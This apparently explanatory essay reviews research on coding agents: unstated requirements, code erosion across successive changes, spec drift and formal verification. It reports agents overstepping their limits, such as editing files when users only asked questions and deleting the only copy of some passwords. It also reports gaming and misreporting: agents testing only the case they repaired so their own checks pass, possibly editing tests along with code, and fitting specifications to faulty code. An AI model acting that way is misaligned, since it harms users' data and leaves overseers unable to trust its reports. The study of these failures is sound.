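Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, TiGanEval, to measure this ability. It has 40 software engineering tasks and 24 research tasks, such as designing a machine learning experiment. AI agents produced the tasks by removing information from complete specifications, and human experts reviewed and repaired every one. Each task has five true requirements, all of which an agent can discover from the code, the records or experiments. The user's first instruction covers none of the five in 39 per cent of the tasks, one in 50 per cent and two in 11 per cent.

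Each task runs as follows:

1. The agent receives the partial instruction. It can read and edit files, rerun recorded cases, carry out experiments and question the user.
2. The agent submits a program, and a hidden set of cases checks it against the five requirements.
3. If the program fails, a language model playing the user receives a description of one practical consequence, such as an order that the shop charged twice. It writes the next instruction without knowing which requirement the program broke.
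4. The agent revises the program and submits it again, up to four times in all.

For comparison, each model also had one attempt at every task with a complete specification. In another set of runs, the researchers told the models to do only what the user explicitly asked. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which eight leading models met all five requirements. It omits the other four models tested, which were small and rarely succeeded even with a complete specification.

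| Model | Complete specification, one submission | Partial instruction, first submission | Partial instruction, by the fourth | Explicit requests only, by the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64 | 11 | 30 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 69 | 5 | 28 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 61 | 3 | 23 | 8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75 | 22 | 59 | 23 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81 | 28 | 63 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81 | 25 | 61 | 39 |
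| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78 | 11 | 31 | 28 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 83 | 19 | 45 | 20 |

On the first submission, these models scored between 53 and 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the complete specification. Skill at building from a complete specification did little to reduce the drop. MiMo-v2.6-Flash had the highest score with the complete specification, 83 per cent, and scored 64 points lower with the partial instruction.

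Success is a strict measure, because a program that meets four of the five requirements counts as a failure. Kimi-K3 met 92 per cent of the individual requirements when it had a complete specification. With a partial one, it met 69 per cent on its first submission and 85 per cent by its fourth. Most of its programs were therefore nearly right by the end, but the shop owner can't use a program that still makes double charges, even if everything else in it is right.

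Feedback helped every model, but none did as well as it did with the complete specification. The limit on submissions explains part of the gap. The user can send at most three messages before the fourth submission, and each describes one failure. In the 89 per cent of tasks where the first instruction covered at most one requirement, the agent therefore had to meet at least one requirement that nobody mentioned. Agents seldom did this once feedback had begun. The best of the eight models met only 18 per cent of the remaining unreported requirements before the user complained about them, and the weakest met 6 per cent.

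Agents often failed to act correctly on the messages they received, so more messages alone would not have been enough. The eight models fixed 45 per cent of reported problems by the next submission and another 15 per cent by the one after, leaving 40 per cent unfixed. In 84 per cent of those unfixed cases, the same model met the requirement when the complete specification stated it, so the difficulty was in working out what the complaint implied.

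The models' first submissions also met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when the researchers told the models to treat the user's messages as evidence about the project than when the models followed the messages literally.

Agents did better when a missing requirement caused a visible failure. In the software tasks, the first submission met 56 to 81 per cent as many requirements as the same model met with a complete specification. In the research tasks, the range was 30 to 66 per cent. A missing software requirement tends to show up when the agent runs the program, but an experiment that lacks a proper control runs without error, so the agent has to learn from the records that it needs one. *RepoMAS* (2026) also found that agents depended on running things. Of the unstated coding requirements its agents discovered, 62 per cent first appeared through feedback from tools and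 another 24 per cent in a final check. Those agents used GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, and the percentages exclude the requirements they missed.

Making the agent plan first did not help. Liu and colleagues gave three models a separate planning phase in which they could investigate the project and question the user but not edit code. Success stayed at 3 per cent for GPT-5.6-Luna, and fell from 22 to 17 per cent for Kimi-K3 and from 25 to 22 per cent for DeepSeek. Kimi-K3 lost three tasks and DeepSeek two, which is too few to show that planning does harm. The agents often stopped investigating too early, wrote plans that covered only some of the requirements, and then followed those plans.

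### From a complaint to the rule behind it

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts from all twelve models and assigned each one a main cause.

| Main cause | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent made up its own rule instead of using the one in the project | 25 |
| The agent's own rerun displayed the failure, but it never fixed it | 21 |
| The agent repaired only the case that the user reported | 11 |
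| The agent followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| The agent never ran the experiment that would have revealed the requirement | 5 |
| A repair broke a requirement that the program had met before | 4 |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same action | 24 |

The first five causes, which account for 72 of the failures, are ways of mishandling available evidence. Small models account for 14 of the 24 breakdowns.

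Repairing only the reported case is a natural mistake, because users describe what went wrong for them and not the general rule. In one task, the user reported that a program fetching data over the network had left a connection open. The actual requirement was that the program close each connection exactly once, whether it read all the data, hit an error or stopped partway, and that it never read from a closed one. An agent could fix the reported case and leave the others broken. The agents that made this mistake also tended to test only the case they had just repaired, so their own tests passed.

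In another task, two models responded differently to the same kind of complaint. A user called Marek wanted a program to check every night whether a company's services still had their approved settings. His first message covered only how to compare the settings, and GPT-5.6-Luna's first program met only that requirement. Marek then complained that a single continuing problem had several open records. Luna looked up how the project defined a record and rewrote the program to match. This removed the duplicates and also met a requirement Marek never mentioned, about when to close a record and what to do if the problem returned. After two more complaints, Luna's program met all five requirements.

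GPT-5.6-Sol began with two requirements met, one more than Luna. It removed the duplicates that Marek had reported, but another symptom of the same fault appeared in the next review. The program passed Sol's check, which relied on Sol's own idea of a record, and Sol submitted the same code twice more. It finished with two requirements met. If an agent resubmits unchanged code, or a complaint keeps coming back in a new form, the user can take that as a sign that the agent has not found the rule.

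Training may contribute to these failures. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, suggests that agents may recognize an implicit requirement and still skip it. Developers reward models for passing tests, so models get no credit for untested behaviour. Developers also often instruct agents to change as little as possible. These practices could explain why an agent would ignore a failure on its own screen, although Liu and colleagues' audit cannot distinguish ignoring a failure from overlooking it.

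TiGanEval makes discovery easier than it often is in practice, because its reviewers confirmed that each requirement had evidence in the project and that the evidence pointed to one correct behaviour. A real shop may have deleted its logs or have documents that contradict one another, as Galois found with its clients. The simulated user is also simpler than a real one. It reports one authored consequence at a time and volunteers nothing else it remembers, whereas a real user might reveal more or notice less.

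The results are also slightly dated. The newest OpenAI models in the test were from the GPT-5.6 generation, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may infer more unstated requirements. The test included no Claude or Gemini models, but the large drop for all eight leading models suggests that the problem was not limited to one developer.

### How often real requests are incomplete

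To see whether this happens outside a benchmark, Liu and colleagues studied 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real work with coding agents. In 56 per cent of them, the first instruction lacked requirements that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52 per cent of the useful requirements that users added later.

The 56 per cent includes both requirements that users knew but had not mentioned and ones they discovered during the work, and only the discovered ones resemble the payment example. The 52 per cent includes anything an agent could have inferred before the user spoke up, even from errors that appeared during the session, while the other 48 per cent had to come from the user. An agent could not have found all of the inferable requirements before it started, and they probably looked more obvious to annotators who knew how the session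 ended.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the full collection, which by September 2026 had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 software projects. In the sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns. Only 59 per cent of the code that agents produced ended up in the users' projects. The developers had all chosen to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical.

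Objections like these reveal only the problems that users notice. Almost everyone needs a program without security holes, but few people ask for one. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on the saved code. It flagged 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines when agents wrote virtually all of the code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote it all. The two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of software, so agents may not be the whole cause. But a user who does not read the code is unlikely to notice the missing requirement until someone exploits the hole.

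### When the agent adds too much

An agent that looks for unstated requirements may also find ones that don't exist. *Adversarial Review* (2026) reports such a case from its test of a method in which AI reviewers question an agent's work. The task was to add one option to the part of an astronomy library that writes tables. Without the reviewers, the agent made a 24-line change that passed the hidden tests. When reviewers were included, one asked what would happen if a user called the `read()` function separately. Nobody had requested any change to reading, but the agent added a new `read()` function and removed an existing setting, and this longer version failed the tests.

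Developers run into this in ordinary work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 16,118 occasions in 20,574 real sessions when a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 10 per cent of these, the agent had gone beyond the request. Some agents treated a question as permission to change code, and others took a small task as a reason to add infrastructure or redesign part of the program. Agents had misread the developer's intention in 27 per cent of the objections, and in 39 per cent of the cases of overreach.

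Overreach made up a smaller share of the objections in early 2026 than in early 2025, and the rate of objections also fell. These figures cannot show whether agents more often add too much or leave things out, because developers can object to an extra file as soon as they see it, but not to the absence of a requirement they have never thought of.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested how agents respond to questions by cutting off 100 real sessions from SWE-chat partway through. A language model then continued each session as a user who asked only "how" or "why" and never requested a change. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked why Kimi had chosen to let a program continue silently after an error. Kimi agreed that this was a mistake, edited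 three files and made a further change that the user had not raised.

Most of these edits were minor, and some affected only comments or documentation. Across all of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the models averaged about 1.5 on a 1-to-10 scale of overreach. But questions are common. In Baumann and colleagues' data, 18 per cent of prompts asked for help understanding existing code, more than asked for new code.

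Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra appear in both Lim and Neo's study and TiGanEval. Kimi succeeded on 22 per cent of the TiGanEval tasks at the first attempt and Terra on 5 per cent. Kimi, which inferred more of what users needed, was also the one that edited files when users had only asked a question. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but a general readiness to act beyond the instruction would produce both results. Training that simply encourages this readiness could make agents better at the payment task and worse at answering questions.

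Better use of evidence would avoid that trade-off. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked agents to tidy a folder that held two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of some passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords. They overreached, because the user wanted only the junk removed, and they also missed the unstated requirement to keep the passwords. An agent that had read the file and looked for another copy could have avoided both mistakes.

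Stating the limits also works, if the user thinks of them. On matched tasks, Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the prompt spelled out what it could touch, but did so in 17 per cent of runs when Qu and colleagues removed that passage. The design of the agent product also mattered. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, exceeded its authority in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 per cent for three less restrictive products.

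### Instructions as a sign of what people value

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, now addresses this problem directly. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, says that models must go beyond interpreting specific instructions and use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The revised spec treats an instruction as usually the clearest signal of what a person values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend.

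This is close to Liu and colleagues' view that instructions are evidence, but OpenAI still wants models to obey. It said in an earlier statement, *our approach to the model spec*, that models should follow a chain of command and should not pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own. The October version keeps an updated chain of command. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The GPT-5.6 models in TiGanEval predate the revision, so their results do not show its effect.

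An agent applying this principle still has to decide which unstated requirements to act on. In the payment example, the logs show that the requested retry would charge customers twice. Nobody who wants a working checkout wants that, so checking for an earlier payment is part of doing what the owner asked. In the astronomy library, the only reason to change `read()` was a reviewer's hypothetical concern, and the requested option worked without the change. The agent could have mentioned the concern and left the function alone.

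Reporting is useful even when the agent is right to act. If the agent tells the owner that most timed-out payments had gone through and that the retry now checks for this, the owner learns something about the shop and can correct the agent if the logs are misleading. A report can also give the owner an easier question to answer. An owner who has never heard of duplicate requests may not know how a retry should handle them, but can immediately say what to do about customers who have already paid twice.

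## Keeping code sound as requirements change

Once a shop's checkout no longer charges anyone twice, the owner will soon want something else from it. The payment company may change how it reports a timeout, or customers who now trust the shop may place orders too large for one parcel. The program then still meets its specification but serves the shop less well.

Lehman, who studied how large programs change over time, argued in a 1980 paper that this normally happens to useful software. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a summary of that paper, describes Lehman's three types of program. An S-program solves a problem that its specification defines completely, such as returning the larger of two numbers. A P-program solves a real problem that a specification can only approximate, such as forecasting the weather. An E-program carries out part of a human activity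 and so becomes part of the world it models. The zoo's turnstile controller is an E-program. Once it works reliably, the zoo may close its staffed gate, and the turnstile then has to admit the prams that used to go through that gate.

Lehman's first law, in the 1996 wording given in *Laws of Software Evolution*, is that people must continually adapt an E-program or it becomes less and less satisfactory. The second is that its complexity increases "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it". According to other laws, organizations change their programs at statistically steady rates. A reader commenting on the 2020 summary objects that Lehman had very little data, which matters most for those numerical claims. There is also a simple argument for the first two laws, since the world changes and each patch gives the next programmer more to take into account.

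Lehman thought engineers could always divide an E-program into modules small enough to specify completely. Tests and proofs then work well on each module, but the program may still need different modules when the world changes.

### What the builders understand

Reducing complexity takes someone who knows what each part of a program is for. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that this knowledge is the main product of programming and that code and documents are secondary. Naur called it a theory, meaning what people need to know to do a job, explain why they do it that way and answer new questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can justify each piece of code and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought no document could hold all of this, because nobody can write down rules for recognizing such resemblances.

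In one of Naur's examples, a second group of programmers wanted to extend a compiler for a larger language and another computer. They received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from the original group. In several major cases, they proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure, although the documents described at length the facilities that made those patches unnecessary. The original programmers spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the original group's advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

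Naur called a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He thought new programmers could not rebuild the theory from documents alone, so they should usually discard the code and solve the problem again.

A coding agent that starts each session afresh can't ask the original programmer about the code. It has only the code and whatever documents earlier sessions left, though it can read these much faster than a person. Reading may not be enough, since the compiler's second group had also read the documents, and Spec Kit's agent rebuilt classes that its own notes described. If the user has not followed the code either, the program is dead in Naur's sense at the end of every session. But Naur wrote about a few human teams, and an agent might manage without the theory.

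### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in nearly this situation. It has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. The specification describes only what the program accepts and produces, so the agent has to choose the internal design. The agent never sees the tests or their results. The study covered agents based on 15 models, all working in Python.

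In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code:

1. Search Python files for exact text or a regular expression, which is a pattern of characters.
2. Add JavaScript and C++.
3. Search by the structure of the code, so that a pattern can contain a placeholder for any expression.
4. Add rules that select parts of the code and fix them automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout its first version has to rework it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. If it gives each language a separate module with a common interface, it can add languages without changing the rest of the program. The third checkpoint is harder to prepare for, because a program designed around characters has no representation of code structure to search. All of these first versions could pass the first checkpoint's tests, which don't measure how much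 work the later checkpoints will take.

In practice, agents tend to squeeze new features into functions that already exist. One agent's search tool ended up with a 117-line function containing a branch for nearly every kind of rule. To measure this, Orlanski and colleagues start from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly one plus the number of places where a function's code branches. They give each function a "mass":

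mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Structural erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a cyclomatic complexity (CC) above 10.

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rules | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Find matches | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| Print a match | 2 | 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

Only the second function is above the limit, so erosion is 72 / (16 + 72 + 6) ≈ 0.77. If the agent moves structural matching into its own function, "find matches" might fall to a CC of 7 and the new function might have a CC of 6. No function is then above 10, so erosion falls to 0, although the program behaves exactly as before.

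A sharp limit makes the measure change abruptly in small programs, but Orlanski and colleagues tried several limits and formulas and found much the same result. They also measured verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns.

### What happened to the programs

No agent passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. GPT 5.5 did best, strictly passing 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8 per cent). Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. In one extreme case, Claude Opus 4.7 replaced a standard routine for reading command-line options with its own loop, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. Over eight checkpoints, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 and its CC rose from 13 to 92.

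The strict score is harsh because every checkpoint reruns all the earlier tests. The first version of the search tool, for example, should skip any file it cannot decode. If it crashes instead and the agent never notices, the tool fails that test at all five checkpoints and scores 0 out of 5, even if it handles everything added later perfectly. Orlanski and colleagues therefore also report an isolated score, which leaves out the earlier tests, and a core score, which counts only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows outright. GPT 5.5's isolated score was 28.1 per cent and its core score was 66.8 per cent. Most of its programs did the main job at most checkpoints but failed on details.

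Core scores, averaged over the agents, also fell from 64.6 per cent at the first checkpoint to 35.5 per cent at the last. Some of that fall may come from harder requirements rather than worse code. Erosion had almost no correlation with whether an agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only a weak one with the next checkpoint's cost (0.17). The number of lines predicted both better. The benchmark therefore shows that agents' code becomes more tangled, but not that this makes the agents fail, at least within eight checkpoints.

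Orlanski and colleagues gave three GPT models a list of bad habits to avoid, which made the code better at the start and lowered GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. But the code still deteriorated at about the same rate as it did without the list, except with GPT 5.4. GPT 5.5 also strictly passed fewer checkpoints, 9.2 per cent instead of 14.8. Telling the models to plan first had similar effects, and the two prompts raised costs by 12 per cent on average.

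For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 public Python projects written by people. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs, while verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44 respectively. Hobby projects had about the same erosion as famous ones, so the difference does not come from comparing agents with only the best human teams. Erosion rose over time in 53 per cent of the human projects. It rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but that figure is less meaningful because an agent's step adds a whole feature, while a person's may change a few lines.

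Snorkel AI, a sponsor of the research, publishes scores for later models on its *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard. The table gives the three pass rates as percentages.

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2 | 20.9 | 65.8 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3 | 27.6 | 72.4 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
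| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.8 | 27.6 | 71.9 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3 | 31.6 | 69.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The last three models ran at a higher effort setting than the first two. GPT-6 Astra has the best strict score on the leaderboard, but it passed only three more checkpoints than GPT 5.5. Its code is less verbose than code in the average human project, but more eroded. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both wrote much more eroded code, with an erosion score of 0.70. The leaderboard does not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

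### Keeping the conversation

An agent might do better if it remembered why it wrote the code as it did. In *EvoCode-Bench*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept a single session open throughout each task. They gave 13 agents 26 tasks, with 227 rounds in total. Each round added a requirement or corrected or contradicted an earlier one, and the tests covered every requirement still in force. An agent that failed a round stopped there and got no credit for later rounds. Agents had four attempts at each task, and a round counted as passed if any attempt passed it.

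Claude Opus 4.7 earned 54 per cent of the available credit, GPT-5.5 earned 52 per cent, and no other agent reached half. When Shen and colleagues replaced the agent's code before each round with a correct reference version, the same two agents solved 77 and 74 per cent of the rounds in a single attempt. Taken together, the agents could solve 57 per cent of the rounds they failed in the continuous test when they started from the reference code. Shen and colleagues infer that the state of an agent's own code causes much of the difficulty.

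The scoring would produce a gap even if agents worked equally well from their own code and from human code. Suppose an agent solves any round 75 per cent of the time with either. One attempt gets through five rounds with probability 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24, and at least one of four independent attempts does so with probability 1 − 0.76⁴ ≈ 0.66. By the ninth round, the probability for four attempts is down to about 0.27. BOBA's finding that verified agent code was nearly as good a base as human code also suggests caution about attributing the gap to agent-written code. Shen and colleagues establish more firmly that agents seldom get through a long series of changes without a mistake, even when they have the whole conversation.

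Missing a current requirement caused 87 to 90 per cent of failures. Agents that lasted longer also began to break working features, or to leave behaviour in place after the user had withdrawn the requirement for it. Old requirements remain in the conversation and the code after they no longer apply. Agents passed 43 per cent of early rounds that only added something, 32 per cent of those that corrected something and 25 per cent of those that contradicted an earlier request.

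Agents scored more than twice as high on tasks that kept the lasting requirements in project documents as on the others. Only four tasks did this, so the documents may not be the reason for the higher scores.

Agents do better when someone reports their failures. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, gave 12 models 61 tasks in existing projects, with up to two corrections at each stage. GPT-6 Astra completed 72 per cent of the tasks. Average success across the models was 40 per cent when agents received all the requirements at the start, 52 per cent when they received them in stages, and 64 per cent when they also received corrections. Repairs were still unreliable. Only 15 per cent of the stages that failed were fully correct after two corrections, and 11 per cent of requirements that the code had met failed at a later check.

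In three-quarters of the failed runs, the agent had not tested what the user would do. It might test an internal routine for merging data while the live service kept using the old one. Rerunning old tests protects a feature only if those tests run the same code that its users do.

### Changing the code, the specification or both

A developer with a written specification has to decide where to make each change. Suppose a shop's specification includes free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and the owner wants to lower the minimum to £40.

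The quickest way is to have the agent edit the code. The shop gets the new limit at once, but the limit in the specification is still £50. This disagreement is called drift. Months later, another agent may read the specification, mistake the £40 limit for a bug and change it back. Many small edits like this also lead to the erosion that Orlanski and colleagues measured.

The developer can instead edit the specification and regenerate the code. This follows Naur's advice to start again, which takes much less work with agents, and it keeps old patches from accumulating. However, if somebody once fixed the handling of an unusual postcode directly in the code, regenerating the code erases that fix. Regenerating one module at a time limits the damage if the modules around it have tests.

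Some spec-driven tools keep both the specification and the code and update them together. The code keeps its fixes and the specification stays readable, but every change takes two edits, and people or agents forget one of them. The seL4 team had this problem when its abstract specification fell behind the prototype. A reader who finds £50 in one file and £40 in the other can't tell from the files which is current.

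Developers can look for drift in several ways:

- Run tests written from the specification after every change. An order for £45 would reveal the new limit. This fails if the agent changes the test along with the code, so the developer should treat an edited test with no matching edit to the specification as a warning.
- Link each test to its requirement, as VeriSpecGen does. When the owner withdraws the £50 limit, the developer can find the tests that enforce it and remove them before an agent restores the old behaviour to satisfy them.
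- If the specification is formal, rerun the proof, which would now fail.
- Have a fresh agent build the program from the specification alone, and compare the two versions on the same inputs. They would disagree about the £45 order. They might also disagree about the postcode, which would reveal a rule that nobody had written down.

None of these checks would catch a false domain assumption, such as the one about the turnstile's damper.

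### Recovering a specification afterwards

Many programs built by conversation have no specification to compare the code with, only a chat that may not be available in the next session. Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, tried to recover specifications from 72 coding sessions at Meta. A language model reads the conversation and the resulting code change, then writes a document giving the purpose, the essential design decisions and any facts that an agent could not discover from the rest of the project. It adds a checklist of required behaviour. A second agent, which sees neither the conversation nor the finished code, tries to make the same change from this document.

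The rebuilt code receives a score out of 6:

score = 3*t* + 2*v* + *a*

Here *t* is the share of the session's tests that pass, *v* is the share of separately written behavioural checks that pass, and *a* is 1 if a model judges that the whole change matches the original intent and 0 otherwise.

One session concerned a tool that deletes leftover records when a customer's account closes. In describing the change, the developer explained that the tool now looks for records before deleting them, but not that a failure to read a record must count separately from a failure to delete one. The code rebuilt from this description failed both tests and passed three of the twelve checks, and the model judged that it did not match, so it scored 3 × 0 + 2 × 0.25 + 0 = 0.5. The code rebuilt from the recovered specification scored 6.

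Across all sessions, recovered specifications averaged 5.06 and the developers' descriptions 4.23. The specifications were also less than a fifth as long as the code changes, on average. Paltenghi and Chandra then had a model revise the specifications that fell short, showing it the original code and a check that the rebuilt code had failed. After up to three rounds, the average rose to 5.74. They kept the best result for each session, so some of the gain may be due to luck over repeated attempts.

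The tests count for half the score but are a weak measure of success, because in 58 per cent of the sessions the code passed them even before the change. The behavioural checks were much better, as the old code did not pass them in any session. With the first set of recovered specifications, 87 per cent of the rebuilt changes passed these checks, but only 54 per cent also passed both the tests and the model's judgement.

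When programs were rebuilt several times from the same specification, pairs of failed attempts resembled each other almost as closely as pairs of successful ones, so a gap in the specification often led separate agents to the same mistake. Comparing a rebuilt program with the one in use is therefore a better way to look for drift than comparing two rebuilds.

These results count against the strongest form of Naur's claim, because an agent with only documents and the surrounding code could often reproduce a change. But Naur judged programmers by how well they handled the next requested change. Paltenghi and Chandra tested one change at a time, in a project that other people had already built and maintained, and did not ask the second agent to extend what it had rebuilt.

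## Which decisions still need a person

An agent can often rebuild a program from a good description, but somebody first had to want that program. People do three things in the loop that an AI might take over: they supply the intent, judge the consequences of what the agent built, and accept responsibility for releasing it. For the shop's checkout, the owner wants paid orders to go through without double charges. Somebody then has to work out how the new retry will affect customers and decide whether that is acceptable. If it charges people twice anyway, somebody has to answer to them. In a small shop one person does all three, so they can look like a single job.

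### Supplying the intent

Agents already do part of this work. In TiGanEval, they met some requirements that users had never thought of. An AI might eventually learn a person's preferences well enough to predict their answer to every question about a program, and would then never need to ask. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, sees no reason in principle why a rich enough formal language could not express feelings, values or relationships, so the subject matter alone would not prevent such predictions.

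Miranda still suspects that people cannot leave it to AI to decide what they want. He thinks knowing what a human wants "may be inseparable from being one", though he admits he doesn't know. This is not a strong argument, because predicting someone's choices does not obviously require sharing their biology.

A better argument is that the user's wishes determine whether a prediction is right. If an agent returns 1, 3, 4 and the user meant 1, 2, 3, 4, the agent is wrong, however often it has guessed correctly before. Sometimes the user has not yet formed a wish to predict. The people who run the depot's package router may have no opinion on whether faster sorting is worth forty stray packages a day until somebody tells them they have to choose. If an agent chose for them, it would be setting the goal rather than discovering what they want.

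Users can also tell an agent to do whatever it thinks best. This is sensible for most details of most programs, and people have always done it with human programmers. The user's share of the work can become very small, but the user still decides how much to delegate and can reclaim a decision after seeing the result.

### What people would read if proofs were cheap

People now supervise agents in large part by reading their code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that they could soon stop. Engineers rarely prove programs correct because, for most systems, they expect bugs to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. Verifying the seL4 microkernel took about 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of C. Language models could make proofs much easier to produce, and their fabrications do little harm here, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof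 and the model tries again. Once proofs are easy to produce, an agent can write the code and the proof together. People would then rarely read the code, just as they now rarely read the machine code that a compiler produces.

When Kleppmann wrote this in December 2025, proofs still needed a specialist's guidance. Eight months later, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed only occasional human direction. Although this proof was in mathematics, not software, it supports his forecast about the cost of proofs.

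Kleppmann acknowledges that when a program is verified, people must trust the specification rather than the code. He regards this as progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof. Miranda divides the work in the same way, with the verifier checking that the program meets the specification and a person checking that the specification describes the right problem.

Few programs can be specified as briefly as Fermat's theorem can be stated, and even a short specification can be wrong, as GPT-4's was for shared list elements. Models sometimes make a specification fit faulty code, and nobody has a complete specification of a web browser to check. Kleppmann suggests that agents could translate between formal and ordinary language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable. But a user who can't read logic would be approving the translation, and the proof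 doesn't show that the translation is accurate. Examples confirmed by the user would help, because a machine can check them directly against the formal version.

### Proving two components together

Large systems also contain specifications that no user sees, one at each boundary between their parts. A program relies on the definition of its programming language, and a compiler relies on the definition of the processor's instructions. Such a definition can fill a book, and a mistake in it can invalidate the proofs on both sides of the boundary. Verifying more of a system therefore seems to require trusting more specifications.

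*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* argues the opposite. If engineers prove all the layers together in one proof system, the specifications in the middle become steps in the proof of a single theorem. An auditor then has to trust only the top specification, which defines what the whole system must do, and the bottom one, which describes whatever the proof assumes about what lies beneath those layers.

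A shop's program and its compiler make a small test of this. The program looks up delivery charges in a table of 100 zones, numbered 0 to 99. The top specification, *T*, requires it to refuse any order for a zone outside the table. An order arrives for zone 100, which would be the 101st entry, and the two proofs rest on different definitions of the programming language:

- The programmers' definition, *L*₁, makes any read past the end of a table return 0. The program refuses orders with a charge of 0, so it refuses this one.
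- The compiler's definition, *L*₂, resembles that of C. Reading past the end is the programmer's mistake, and the compiler may then do anything.

With *H* for the description of the processor, the engineers have proved:

program, *L*₁ ⊢ *T*

compiler, *H* ⊢ *L*₂

Both proofs are valid, but the shop is not safe. The compiled program might read whatever is next in memory, find a 7 and accept the order with a £7 delivery charge. The compiler might even have removed the check for 0.

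To prove that the program and compiler together satisfy *T*, the engineers also need *L*₂ ⊢ *L*₁. That proof fails because nothing in *L*₂ guarantees a 0, so they discover the disagreement before any customer does. They can make the program check the zone number before it reads the table, or make the compiler return 0. Either way, the joint proof can then succeed, and nobody has to read the language definition to trust *T*. If that definition also contains a mistake about dividing by zero, the mistake cannot affect the result because this program never divides by zero.

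The argument covers the steps between *T* and *H*, but it doesn't show that *T* is what the shop needs or that *H* holds. Suppose the shop has stopped delivering to zone 40 and nobody told the person who wrote *T*. The program still accepts orders for zone 40, and its proof is still valid. *T* also doesn't limit how long a customer waits. A fault in the processor would break *H*, and the proof checker has to be reliable too.

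Engineers have built small systems this way. The essay describes an internet-controlled lightbulb with one proof covering all its digital parts, down to the hardware, and a garage-door opener, demonstrated on a Lego garage, that responds only to the holder of a secret key. Even if a full-sized door responded only to its owner, it could still close on a child.

### Judging the consequences

To foresee that accident, a machine would need a description of the door and the child as well as the software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes giving AI systems such descriptions. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm, relative to the model. The structure is close to Zave and Jackson's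 relation, with the world model in place of the domain assumptions. The proposal is the most ambitious case for letting machines predict consequences, but people would still decide which risks are acceptable, ideally through collective deliberation.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also hold only while conditions stay similar, and human drivers, for instance, may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars. Dalrymple and colleagues want to follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent.

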